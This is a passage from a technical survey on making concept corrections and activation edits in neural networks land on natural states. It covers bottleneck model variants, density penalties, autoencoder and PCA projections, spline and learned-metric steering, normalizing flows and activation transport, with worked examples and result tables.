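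The penalty also makes the replacement more like the vectors the label predictor trained on, because it pulls the embeddings for "present" toward μ⁺. De Santis and colleagues measured this clustering using a score that approaches 1 as the two groups become more compact and farther apart. On restaurant reviews, V-CEM scored 0.59 and the CEM scored 0.33.

Without noise or corrections, V-CEM was about as accurate as the CEM on faces (64.5% for both) and restaurant reviews (79.6% against 80.1%), and more accurate at adding two handwritten digits (73.1% against 69.8%). With noise, corrections barely helped the CEM but helped V-CEM about as much as they helped ordinary bottleneck models. Film reviews were the only dataset on which corrections helped ProbCBM more than V-CEM.

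De Santis and colleagues corrected only the concepts that the model had got wrong, so the embeddings of all the others still came from the noisy input. They tested only random noise, and V-CEM cannot recognise an unusual input. Unlike MixCEM, V-CEM has no residual after a correction, so when every concept is corrected, its prediction depends only on the concept values. This is a serious limit when the concept set is incomplete.

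### Limiting or updating what the image adds

The image can also influence the answer without adding anything to the concept representations. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, use a small set of formulas, called experts, each of which computes an answer from the concepts. A selector looks at the image and chooses an expert:

p(y | x, c) = Σ_m p(m | x) · p(y | c, expert m).

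If the model uses only the chosen expert, the image can add little information beyond the concepts. With five experts to choose from, it adds at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. That can make up for some missing concepts, and in experiments on incomplete bird and animal data, several experts did better than one.

De Santis and colleagues tested corrections on inputs made of 90% original signal and 10% random noise. In tasks with a numerical answer, a version that searches for short formulas had close to zero error once every concept was correct. For a pendulum, its formula for the horizontal position was 8 sin θ + 10, where θ is the angle, so a correct angle gives a correct position however noisy the image is. On classification tasks, a version with linear experts responded best to corrections among the models whose complete set of formulas a person can inspect.

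However, corrections do not affect the selector. If noise makes it pick the wrong expert, correct concepts go into the wrong formula. The selector is an ordinary neural network, so a user cannot easily see why it chose a particular expert.

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep a side channel but let corrections change it. Their model predicts a joint normal distribution over concept logits and unlabelled residual numbers. When a user sets the concept logits to new values z, the expected residual moves from μ_r to

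μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where μ_c holds the predicted concept logits, Σ_cc their covariances, and Σ_rc the covariances between residuals and concepts. With one concept of variance 1, a covariance of 0.6 and a correction that raises the logit from −1 to 2, the expected residual rises by 0.6 · 3 = 1.8. This addresses the problem of a side channel that continues to support the old answer after a correction. It offers less protection against noise, because the model computes the original residual and all the covariances from the same image.

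### When a concept is missing or undetectable

Real photographs make it hard to tell why a correction failed, since nobody knows exactly which concepts determine the answer. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic test where those concepts are known. The task is to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, and a rule based on the robots' body parts determines the right answer.

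One relevant concept is whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat, and the feet come in ten designs. Skirzyński and colleagues trained the models on robots with six of these designs and tested them on all ten. One concept set contained the true concept, foot shape. The other listed the six known designs separately, as an annotator who had seen only the training robots might. In the test, 40% of the robots had a new design. All six foot concepts in the second set are false for these robots, so even a perfect correction cannot indicate whether their feet are pointy.

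The table shows accuracy when all corrections are right. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88%.

| Foot concepts | Model | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True foot shape | One number | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| True foot shape | CEM | 84.2% | 87.8% | 89.3% | 89.2% |
| True foot shape | ProbCBM | 86.8% | 87.2% | 88.2% | 90.2% |
| Six known designs | One number | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
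| Six known designs | CEM | 85.8% | 88.0% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
| Six known designs | ProbCBM | 86.1% | 84.7% | 83.3% | 86.1% |

With the six designs as concepts, the fully corrected one-number model was right on 92% of robots with familiar feet but only 77% of those with new feet. A CEM could in principle do better, because its embeddings can carry the missing foot shape. The embeddings did contain this information, since a probe trained on robots with new feet predicted their foot shape with 99% accuracy. But a probe trained on robots with familiar feet was right on the new ones only 30% to 90% of the time. The label predictor had also been trained only on familiar feet, so it could not use the information in this unfamiliar form.

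ProbCBM failed for another reason. At the resolution used, the models could not detect whether a robot had knees, so their guesses were at chance level. ProbCBM trains its vectors for "present" and "absent" to match its concept detector, so the two vectors are nearly identical for an undetectable concept. Correcting "has knees" therefore gives the label predictor almost no information and removes whatever the image-based vector contained. This explains why accuracy fell after the first few corrections.

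The tests did not include MixCEM. Its prior-error loss uses the true concept values to choose global embeddings, so it should push the two embeddings for "has knees" apart even if the model cannot detect knees. A prediction near 0.5 would also close the gate. MixCEM has no obvious remedy for the new feet, because any information about them has to pass through residuals that the label predictor was not trained on.

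Corrections are also less useful when the user makes mistakes, which are more likely on a poor image. Across the two concept sets combined, a simulated expert who was right about 80% of the time on every concept gave the one-number model 42% of the benefit of perfect corrections. A language model with about the same overall accuracy gave it only 11%, because its errors were mostly on the knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Most other experiments in this section used perfect corrections, so the real gains would be smaller on images so noisy that people also misread them.

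Skirzyński and colleagues also describe a test for leakage that needs no expert. They rounded a model's own concept predictions to 0 or 1 and entered them as if they were corrections. Rounding doesn't change whether a concept is predicted to be present, so accuracy should hardly change. In models trained on automatically generated concepts, accuracy fell about as much as when they entered the true values. Those models had relied on the exact size of the scores, and any correction removes that information.

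### How corruption changes the concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested how ten kinds of input corruption, such as noise, fog and missing patches, affect the bottlenecks of three models that compute concepts from CLIP's representation of an image. They did not test interventions, but their results show how much a user would have to correct.

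At the highest severity, CLIP's representation still pointed in broadly the same direction as that of the clean image, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.72. The concepts changed much more, with the most active concept changing in 82–91% of ImageNet photographs and 89–100% of bird photographs, averaged over the ten corruptions. The ImageNet versions of these models have between 2,048 and 4,589 concepts, so a user could not restore the bottleneck by correcting every concept, as was possible in the experiments with six or 112 concepts.

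The study also shows how a check for unusual states can miss the damage. In one model, the overall size of the activations changed by less than 0.1%. But the label predictor divides each concept's activation by its standard deviation, which was only about 0.00003. A drop of 0.00008 in one concept therefore moved it from 4.4 to 1.6 standard deviations above its mean. Together with similar changes in other concepts, this changed the prediction from cockatoo to egret. A test of whether a state was natural before an edit should use the same scaling as the layer that receives it.

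Some concepts moved far more than others. Zhang and colleagues removed the least stable ones and retrained the label predictor on clean images. At medium severity, this raised accuracy on corrupted images by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on the bird images, while randomly chosen subsets of the same size never helped. Users would also have fewer concepts to check.

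## Repairing an edit with a density term, an autoencoder or a fitted manifold

If the network can't be retrained, the edit has to change instead. The probe method from the first section keeps the edited activation close to the original, but an activation can be close to a natural one and still be very unusual.

### The closest state and the most probable state

An example layer has only two coordinates, a and b. On ordinary inputs they are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.9, so they are usually high or low together. One input produces the activation (0, 0), and the probe outputs the wanted concept value only if a is 2. The closest activation that meets this condition is (2, 0).

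The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a state is, given the spread and correlation of the coordinates. Here it is

D² = a² + (b − 0.9a)² / 0.19.

The second term compares b with 0.9a, its average value for a given a, and 0.19 is the variance of b around that average. For 95% of natural states, D² is below about 6. The state (2, 0) has D² = 4 + 1.8² / 0.19 = 21.1. The most probable state with a = 2 is (2, 1.8), where D² is 4. This state is farther from the start than (2, 0), at a distance of 2.7 instead of 2, but its probability density is about 5,000 times as high.

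The more natural edit also changes b, which the user didn't ask for. Suppose a tracks fluid in the lungs on a chest X-ray and b tracks an enlarged heart. A doctor who corrects only the fluid might welcome the change to b, because the two findings often occur together and the model may have missed both. But if the doctor can see that the heart is a normal size, (2, 0) describes this patient better, and raising b makes the state more typical but less accurate. A researcher who wants to know what a does on its own would also want b to stay fixed. No repair method can determine which edit is right, so the user has to decide which other concepts should stay fixed and include them in the wanted values.

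With only a distance penalty, getting a more natural state means making a smaller edit. On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 0), D² passes the limit of 6 when a is about 1.07, so an edit within the limit covers only about half of the required change. Laguna and colleagues recommend tuning λ, the weight of the concept loss, if edited activations need to stay plausible, but lower values of λ made interventions less effective on both the synthetic data and animal photographs.

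Their plot of the synthetic activations shows only the two main axes of variation, so a problem like the one in this example may not be visible in it. In the example, the main axis runs along (1, 1), and (2, 0) is only 1.03 standard deviations from the mean along it. Along the other axis, where natural states hardly vary, (2, 0) is 4.5 standard deviations from the mean. Some edits that looked ordinary at λ = 0.2 may therefore have been unusual along axes the plot doesn't show.

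The choice of distance also matters. When Laguna and colleagues replaced Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two activations, interventions on the original networks became less effective, and on the animal photographs they slightly lowered the AUROC. Laguna and colleagues suggest choosing a distance that suits the network's activations. A simple option is to measure the change from z to z′ with the Mahalanobis distance, which gives (2, 1.8) directly in the example.

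### Adding a density term

A more general repair adds a reward for probable states to the probe objective:

λ · L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′) − β · log p(z′).

The first two terms are the concept loss and the distance, as before. The new term uses p, an estimate of the density of natural activations, and β sets its weight.

The idea comes from research on counterfactual explanations, which look for a small change to an input that would change a model's answer. *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) notes that the usual objective, a loss plus a distance penalty, does not account for whether the result lies on the data manifold. *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data* (2025) minimises ½‖δ‖² − β · log p for a change δ to a row of a table, where p is a density computed from a compressed code of the row. It also requires the changed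 row to lie exactly on the classifier's decision boundary.

In the two-coordinate example, the same objective with the requirement a = 2 gives

b = 1.8β / (β + 0.19).

With β = 0, the result is the closest state, (2, 0). With β = 0.1, b rises to 0.62 and D² falls to 11.3, still above the limit of 6. D² falls below that limit once β reaches about 0.37. With β = 1, the edit reaches (2, 1.51), where D² is 4.4.

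A very large β causes a different problem, because the result then depends only on the wanted concept value, not on the input. From the start (0, −1), which is also within the 95% limit, the edit again approaches (2, 1.8) as β grows. In a real layer, such an edit would erase the bird's other features along with its wing colour.

The harder part is estimating p. Even a single normal distribution over 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million variances and covariances, and real activations are not normally distributed. Normalizing flows, the subject of the next section, can learn exact densities. An unnormalized score is enough for the objective, because multiplying p by a constant doesn't change which z′ is best. ECCCo, one of the search methods in *Counterfactual Training* (2026), uses an energy, an unnormalized score that is low for likely inputs and high for unlikely ones.

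A substitute that needs much less computation only limits each component of the activation separately. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) records the lowest and highest value that each component takes on a validation set. An edit then moves the chosen component to the end of its range in the requested direction. This avoids a fixed step, which would be too weak for some images and too strong for others. But it doesn't limit how components combine, and the paper calls it "a trust region rather than a manifold guarantee". In the example, both coordinates of (2, 0) are within their usual ranges, so the state would pass this check.

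### Projecting onto a principal subspace

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which natural activations vary most. If the columns of V are the first few of these directions and μ is the average activation, the projection of an edited state is

μ + V Vᵀ (z′ − μ).

This removes everything that lies in the directions PCA left out. In the example, keeping only the main direction, (1, 1), turns the state (2, 0) into (1, 1). The new state is very natural, but a falls from 2 to 1, so the projection undoes half of the edit. Searching within the subspace from the start is better. The only state there with a = 2 is (2, 2), which is almost as natural as the most probable one.

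Another option is to leave the edited state unconstrained and penalise its reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the state and its projection. The table compares this error with D².

| State | How it arises | D² | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | Closest state with a = 2 | 21.1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | Projection of (2, 0) | 1.1 | 0 |
| (2, 1.8) | Most probable state with a = 2 | 4.0 | 0.02 |
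| (2, 2) | State in the subspace with a = 2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| (10, 10) | Far along the main direction | 105.3 | 0 |

The last row shows the weakness of this penalty, which is lower for (10, 10) than for (2, 0) although (10, 10) is far less natural. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that this happens with any PCA projection. For centred data, any state in the subspace has the form Vc for some vector c. Since the columns of V are perpendicular and have length 1, VᵀV is the identity, so the projection of Vc is V(VᵀV)c = Vc. Its error is therefore zero, however long c is. A reconstruction penalty therefore needs to be combined with a limit on how far the state moves within the subspace.

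### Loose and tight autoencoders

Unlike PCA, an autoencoder can follow a curved region. Its encoder compresses an activation into a shorter code, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from it. Training minimises the reconstruction error on natural activations. One can pass an edited state through the autoencoder and use the output, or add the edited state's reconstruction error to the objective. *DA-DGCEx* (2021) adds this error when generating counterfactual inputs, because an autoencoder trained on ordinary data should rebuild ordinary inputs more accurately than unusual ones.

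That assumption fails if the autoencoder is too expressive. In the extreme case, with a code as long as the activation, it can learn to copy its input. An unnatural state then passes through unchanged, with no reconstruction error. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) warns that expressive autoencoders can sometimes rebuild unusual inputs with low error.

Shortening the code prevents plain copying but not every failure. Bouman and Heskes give an example with data on the diagonal, at multiples of (1, 1). An autoencoder with ReLU units and a one-number code can learn to rebuild these points perfectly, and it then also rebuilds points arbitrarily far out on the same diagonal. They observed similar failures when they trained small nonlinear autoencoders on more complex two-dimensional data. An autoencoder can also rebuild points in the gap between two groups of natural data, which is where a half-finished edit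 of a yes-or-no concept may end up.

A tight autoencoder discards details instead. Even PCA changes a natural state such as (1, 0.5) into (0.75, 0.75). In a bird classifier, the lost detail could separate two similar species, so the answer might change even without a concept edit. To check for this, one can pass unedited activations through the autoencoder and measure how much accuracy the network loses.

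One way to keep the details is to add back what the autoencoder could not rebuild:

z′_repaired = dec(enc(z′)) + [z − dec(enc(z))].

Without an edit, this returns exactly z. But the part in brackets comes from the original activation, so it may still carry evidence for the old concept value, like the side channels of the hybrid bottlenecks. It can also be inconsistent with the edited part.

Some autoencoders reproduce unusual inputs too well, and fixes often restrict what they can reconstruct. Bouman and Heskes discuss one design that reconstructs each input using stored examples of normal data. It reproduced fewer unusual inputs but was much worse at reconstruction. A stable autoencoder is also hard to build from very few examples, according to *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*.

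### Searching in the autoencoder's code

One can also search for a better code and decode it, instead of repairing a finished edit. The decoder then produces every state the search considers. *Counterfactual Activation Editing for Post-hoc Prosody and Mispronunciation Correction in TTS Models* (Lee, Stitsyuk and colleagues, 2025) tried this on Tacotron 2, a frozen text-to-speech network of about 28 million parameters, to change the pitch, length or loudness of individual sounds.

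They first trained a probe to predict these properties from the activations of the last encoder layer. They then trained a variational autoencoder to compress each activation into a code of 16 numbers, with the codes pushed toward a simple distribution during training. To raise the pitch of a sound, they repeatedly moved its code a small step in the direction that most increased the probe's pitch prediction for the decoded activation.

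This changed the speech more precisely than editing the activations directly or moving them toward values seen in training. The latter often led to missing or mispronounced sounds. Large changes could still push the code into a region that belonged to a different sound, so Lee and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between the code and a prototype, a typical code reconstructed from a learned list. This penalty was crucial for keeping the speech intelligible after large edits. The properties also remained entangled, so changing a sound's length changed its pitch slightly.

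The same method corrected mispronunciations. In 78 test sentences, the share of words that a speech recogniser got wrong fell from 15.1% to 5.6%, and 20 listeners preferred the corrected speech. The test only compared speech before and after correction, so it doesn't show how much the autoencoder contributed.

### Following a curve through class averages

Some concepts have more than two values, and the values have a natural order. A language model can represent the days of the week, for example, as a loop of activations in which Monday lies between Sunday and Tuesday. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a curve to such activations and steered along it. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 language model, and questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The procedure has four steps:

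1. Record the activations at layer 28 and reduce them to 64 numbers with PCA.
2. Average the activations of all questions that have the same correct answer.
3. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces, through these averages in their natural order. It is a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open curve for letters and ages.
4. To steer from Tuesday to Friday, replace the model's activation with points along the curve between the two averages.

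Straight-line steering moves between the same two averages along (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁, as t goes from 0 to 1. Steering along the curve instead uses t to set the position on the spline, so the path passes near Wednesday and Thursday.

Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve to the model's natural answer probabilities and measured how far the steered probabilities were from it. They used the Bhattacharyya distance between distributions p and q, −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when p and q are equal. The table shows the average distance along the path.

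| Task | Straight line | Spline |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Probability moved smoothly from one day to the next along the spline, but jumped between non-neighbouring days along the straight line. Near the middle of the straight line, unrelated words sometimes had more probability than any single day.

A test in the opposite direction gave similar results. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path through natural answer probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the spline in the search. For weekdays, the activations they found matched the spline path with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weakest for ages, with an R² of 0.47 for the spline and 0.24 for the straight line.

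The approach also worked in two dimensions. When the model learned a 5 × 5 grid of words from its prompt, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a curved surface and could move the model's position vertically with little horizontal change. In a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, steering along a straight line produced blurred cars halfway along the path, while steering along the curved path moved the car smoothly up the hill.

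*The Shape of Beliefs*, discussed in the first section, shows that such a path may work only over a limited range. Llama-3.2-1B was given numbers drawn from a bell curve and predicted more. The researchers fitted a spline through class averages and also built a curved path from probes, each trained to recognise one value of the bell curve's mean. The probe-based path kept the spread of the predictions nearly constant only while the mean moved from 300 to about 500. Individual probes also stopped working on values far from those they were trained on, so a single probe direction can be unreliable for a large edit.

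In the experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues, the straight path and the spline have the same endpoints, so both methods insert the same activation when changing Tuesday completely to Friday. The spline only improves the states in between, which matter for partial edits and for quantities that a user wants to adjust gradually. Replacing an activation with a class average can also remove other information about the input that the original activation encoded within the 64 dimensions.

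### Learning the geometry without class labels

A spline requires someone to label each prompt with its answer and to know the order of the answers. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) instead tried to learn the path from the model's outputs. They used a Riemannian metric, a rule for measuring length that can differ from place to place, so the shortest path can bend rather than follow the usual straight line.

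Their method first trains an autoencoder so that the distance between two codes matches how different the model's answers are. The measure is the Hellinger distance, ‖√p − √q‖ / √2, which is 0 for identical answer probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. For weekdays, the method needs a list of the seven day names, but it doesn't need a label for each prompt or the order of the days. It then looks for the path between two activations with the smallest length

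Σ √(‖JΔ‖² + ε‖Δ‖²).

Here Δ is the step from one point on the path to the next, J describes how a small change in the activation changes its code, and ε is a small constant. A step counts as long if it greatly changes the code, and therefore the predicted answer.

The tests used the same four tasks and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average distance from natural answers along the path, followed by the probability of the target answer at the end. The straight line and the spline had the same final probability.

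| Task | Distance: straight line | Distance: spline | Distance: learned metric | Target: straight line or spline | Target: learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 4.9% | 20.2% |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 12.8% | 46.7% |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 13.8% | 78.5% |

The learned metric reached the target more strongly on every task. Its path was more natural for weekdays and months but less natural for letters and ages, which have more possible answers.

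These results don't show that the metric caused the improvement. The straight line and the spline changed only a 64-dimensional part of the activation, while the learned method replaced all 4,096 numbers. When Oozeer and colleagues trained autoencoders on the 64-dimensional version, none of the 22 combinations of autoencoder and task they tested steered the model better than a straight line. The autoencoders included an ordinary one trained only for reconstruction. The comparison lacks a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions, so replacing the whole activation could account for much of the gain.

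In the earlier study, the spline kept the answers much closer to natural ones than the straight line did. In these tests the two were nearly equal, but neither steered the model well. On the weekday task, a day name was the model's most likely next word at only 4–5% of the points along either path. A path that barely changes the answer can also score well for naturalness, so distance from natural answers is only informative together with the target probability.

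On the weekdays task, Oozeer and colleagues also computed the exact effect of each step on the model's answer instead of using the trained encoder. The paths were almost the same, so the encoder seems to be a good approximation on that task. It also took 30 seconds per pair of days, compared with about three minutes for the exact computation. However, both versions measure changes in the answer, so a step that leaves the answer unchanged has almost no length, even if it leads to activations that the network never produces. A path with such steps can still cause the dormant changes described earlier, which appear only in another context.

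### What carries over to yes-or-no concepts

Most of the concepts in these experiments are ordered or cyclic. A binary concept such as "has white wings" has only two class averages, so a spline through them is a straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues did not test refusal or sycophancy, and they leave open whether such concepts have a similar geometry.

The idea of following natural variation can still apply, because natural activations also vary around each edited state. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, used this local variation to erase yes-or-no concepts, which means changing activations so that a probe can no longer read the concept. Their method repeats these steps:

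1. Find the natural activations nearest to the current state and use PCA to find the main directions in which they vary.
2. Compute the direction that most changes a nonlinear probe's prediction, and keep only the part that lies along these local directions. Give more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more.
3. Move the state by no more than a fixed fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

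The weighting in the second step would also help in the two-coordinate example. The probe's direction is (1, 0), but the weighted direction changes b by 0.63 for each unit of a. An edit along it reaches (2, 1.25), where D² is 5.6, just within the limit. Weighting each direction by the variance instead of the standard deviation would take the edit to (2, 1.8), the most probable state with a = 2.

Avitan and colleagues tested erasure on 13 language models with up to 27 billion parameters and three concepts: gender, sycophancy and the safety of a response. Each test had a control concept that the edit should preserve, such as profession when the edit erases gender. The table shows how accurately a new probe could still predict the erased concept, in percentage points above the accuracy of always guessing the more common value. Brackets give the number of tests, out of 39, in which the method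 stayed within the allowed damage to the control concept.

| Allowed loss of control accuracy | With local limits | Without local limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.6 (33) | 5.7 (20) |
| 3 points | 0.0 (37) | 9.8 (30) |
| 5 points | 0.0 (38) | 10.0 (32) |
| 10 points | 0.0 (39) | 9.8 (33) |

Both versions started with the same simple erasure steps and used nonlinear probes. The version restricted to local directions removed more of the concept and stayed within the allowed damage more often. Avitan and colleagues credit this restriction, but some of the difference could come from the other version using a single step size for all activations instead of adapting it to each one. The advantage also depends on the concept. The local method helped most with gender, which is strongly correlated with profession, and added nothing for sycophancy, which simple linear methods already erased.

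This is the best evidence that natural local directions help with yes-or-no concepts, but it comes from erasing concepts rather than setting them. Erasure should remove all information about wing colour from the state, whereas a correction should make the state resemble one for a bird with white wings. The tests also used probes to read the edited activations and did not measure how the language models' answers changed.

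*Curveball Steering* (2026) is closer to ordinary steering. It moves activations along curved paths in a nonlinear version of PCA, then adds back the part of each activation that this representation leaves out. It consistently outperformed straight-line steering on several behavioural traits in Llama and Phi models. Curved paths can therefore help even for concepts without an obvious order like that of the weekdays.

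Local methods need enough natural activations near each state the edit passes through, and Avitan and colleagues warn that their estimate gets worse where activations are sparse or the region curves strongly. Sparsity is a particular problem for rare concepts. If only 3% of the birds in the training set have a certain marking, an edit that adds it moves toward a region with few examples, so the estimated directions become less reliable as the edit approaches its target.

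## Learning edits that end on natural states: normalizing flows and transport maps

A density term depends on an accurate estimate of how common each activation is, and a single normal distribution estimates this poorly. A normalizing flow can learn a much more flexible density. It also gives every activation a second set of coordinates, in which a user can change a concept before converting the result back. Other methods work without a density model. Some learn to map activations without a concept to where activations with it lie, and others train the edit itself to land near natural states.

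### How a normalizing flow works

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network T that turns an activation h into a list of numbers u = T(h) of the same length. Training adjusts T until the transformed natural activations roughly follow a standard normal distribution, in which the numbers are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. According to *Normalizing Flows for Interventional Density Estimation* (2022), these flows are called normalizing because a suitable invertible function can turn any regular continuous distribution into a normal one.

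The density of an activation is then

log p(h) = log N(T(h)) + log |det J(h)|,

where N is the standard normal density and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of T's derivatives at h. The determinant measures how much T stretches the space around h. If T has to spread out the activations in some region to make them look normal, they were tightly packed there, so the second term raises the density. Training maximises the average of log p(h) over natural activations.

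The two-coordinate layer from the previous section, where a and b have a correlation of 0.9, has an exact flow:

u₁ = a, u₂ = (b − 0.9a) / 0.436.

The determinant is 1 / 0.436, or 2.29, everywhere. The closest edited state, (2, 0), becomes (2, −4.13), whose squared length is 21.1. The most probable state with a = 2, (2, 1.8), becomes (2, 0), whose squared length is 4. These squared lengths match the earlier values of D².

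Practical flows need nonlinear transformations that are easy to invert. Most use coupling layers, which split the numbers into two halves, x₁ and x₂, keep x₁, and replace x₂ with x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁). The functions s and t can be ordinary neural networks, because inverting the layer only requires recomputing them from x₁, subtracting t and dividing by exp(s). The log-determinant is the sum of the outputs of s. Shuffling the numbers between layers ensures that all of them eventually change.

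### Using the density to judge an edit

The flow's log p can be used directly in the density-penalised edit, but maximising it is the wrong goal when there are many coordinates. In 2,048 dimensions, the standard normal density is highest at the origin, yet nearly every draw lies at a distance of 43 to 48 from it. If T stretches space by about the same amount everywhere, maximising log p therefore moves the activation toward a state that ordinary inputs almost never produce. It is safer to require a log p within the range of natural activations.

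The density estimate is also least reliable away from natural activations, where the edit depends on it most. T is trained only on natural activations and has to extrapolate elsewhere, so a search for high density may find a point where the flow's estimate is wrong.

Researchers have mostly used flow densities to edit inputs. *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (2024) uses a separate density for each class to keep altered data plausible. It uses flows instead of mixtures of normal distributions, which are too rigid, and kernel density estimates, which break down in high dimensions. *CeFlow* (2023) uses flows to find counterfactuals for rows of a table. Tables typically have far fewer columns than a hidden layer has coordinates, so success on them is weak evidence that the method would work on a layer with thousands.

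### Changing a concept in flow coordinates

The second use is to convert the activation to u, change the part of u that represents the concept, and convert back with T⁻¹. In the example, the activation (0, 0) gives u = (0, 0). Setting u₁ to 2 and converting back gives (2, 1.8), the most probable state with a = 2. The same edit moves (0, −1) to (2, 0.8). A very strong density penalty would move both activations to (2, 1.8), whereas the flow edit preserves how far b was below its usual value for a given a.

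This works because a has its own coordinate and b is measured relative to it. Another flow fits the same data equally well:

w₁ = b, w₂ = (a − 0.9b) / 0.436.

It assigns every activation the same density as the other flow does. But starting from (0, 0) and changing only w₂ until a is 2 raises w₂ to 4.59 and produces the unnatural state (2, 0). Invertibility only guarantees that every u corresponds to some activation. That activation is natural only if u looks like a typical draw from the normal distribution, and 4.59 is far too large for that. Since both flows have the same likelihood, maximum-likelihood training doesn't favor either one, so something else has to tie the coordinates to the concept.

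Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, used pairs of images for this. They put an invertible network on a hidden layer of a frozen network and divided its output into one group of numbers, or factor, for each concept, plus a residual factor for everything else. Each pair shared a concept, such as two animals of the same species. For the shared concept's factor F, the loss contains

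‖T(zᵇ)_F − σ T(zᵃ)_F‖² / (1 − σ²),

where zᵃ and zᵇ are the two activations and σ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation expected between them. The loss treats every other factor as uncorrelated between the two images. It also treats the factors of a single image as independent, and this is what makes edits safe. If the factors really are independent, the species factor of one image and the remaining factors of another form an ordinary draw, so T⁻¹ should return a natural activation.

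Esser and colleagues tested this on autoencoders, which can decode an edited activation into a picture. Swapping the species factor changed the animal but kept its gaze direction. Moving in a straight line between two images in flow coordinates produced meaningful pictures, whereas doing so in the original hidden layer produced pictures that looked like double exposures. They also decoded randomly drawn values of u. On faces, the resulting images scored 20.2 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 30.3 for the best of five other generative models.

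Correlated concepts remained a problem. Esser and colleagues made faces more bearded by moving along the average difference between faces with and without beards. In three of the four examples they show, this also changed the person's gender. As in the chest X-ray example, the more typical edit also changed something the user may have wanted to keep.

They also tested classifiers. In a network that recognised coloured digits, random changes to the digit factor altered the prediction, while changes to the colour factor hardly did. In the same kind of test on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, predictions were sensitive to how round the shapes were but not to how grey the image was. These results show which concepts the classifiers use, but not whether correcting a mistaken concept would make the predictions more accurate.

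### Little direct evidence for hidden layers

Later work continues to use flows as coordinates. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) uses invertible networks to interpret and alter the representations of existing networks without retraining them. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) puts a flow on the sentence vector of a frozen text autoencoder, so a user can edit the sentence in flow coordinates and convert the result back.

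*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) instead uses flows during training. The method adds a concept layer to a frozen network and represents each concept by a vector. For each concept, a flow learns how the vector depends on the input and on whether the concept is present. Sampling from the flow with the label flipped produces, for example, a "yellow belly" vector for a bird without one. Training then penalises any change in the output when this vector replaces the original, because an absent concept should not affect the output.

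That may make explanations more trustworthy, but it also trains the model to ignore an edit that someone asking a what-if question would want to make. The flow also has to extrapolate, because no training photograph shows the same bird with a yellow belly. Rountree and colleagues tested the method on aircraft control, driving and bird classification, but they did not use the flow to repair edits at test time.

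There is therefore little evidence for using flow densities to repair concept edits in hidden layers. The obvious experiment would correct concepts in a frozen classifier with the flow's density term, without it, and with a prior that needs less compute, such as PCA with a limit on distance, then compare the accuracy of the answers. No such comparison seems to have been published. For now, the argument for flow densities rests on the mathematics, on edits to inputs, and on how decoded pictures look.

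### Transporting one neuron at a time

A transport map needs two groups of activations, one without the concept and one with it, and learns to carry the first group onto the second. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, designed a very cheap version called Activation Transport. It handles each neuron separately:

1. Record the neuron's values on sentences without the concept and on an equal number of sentences with it.
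2. Sort both lists and pair the lowest value with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. In one dimension, this pairing moves the values at the least total cost.
3. Fit a straight line, ωx + δ, through the pairs by least squares.
4. At test time, replace the neuron's value x with (1 − λ)x + λ(ωx + δ), where the strength λ runs from 0 (no edit) to 1 (full transport).

Suppose a neuron takes the values −4, 0 and 4 without the concept and 9, 10 and 11 with it. Ordinary steering adds the difference between the averages, 10, and produces 6, 10 and 14. Of these, 6 and 14 lie outside the range seen with the concept. The fitted line, 0.25x + 10, gives exactly 9, 10 and 11.

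Rodríguez and colleagues fit the maps layer by layer and rerun the network after each one, so that later maps account for earlier edits. When they remove a concept, they leave a neuron unchanged if its value falls outside the range on which they fitted its line. Without this limit, the text model's predictions on ordinary text got worse.

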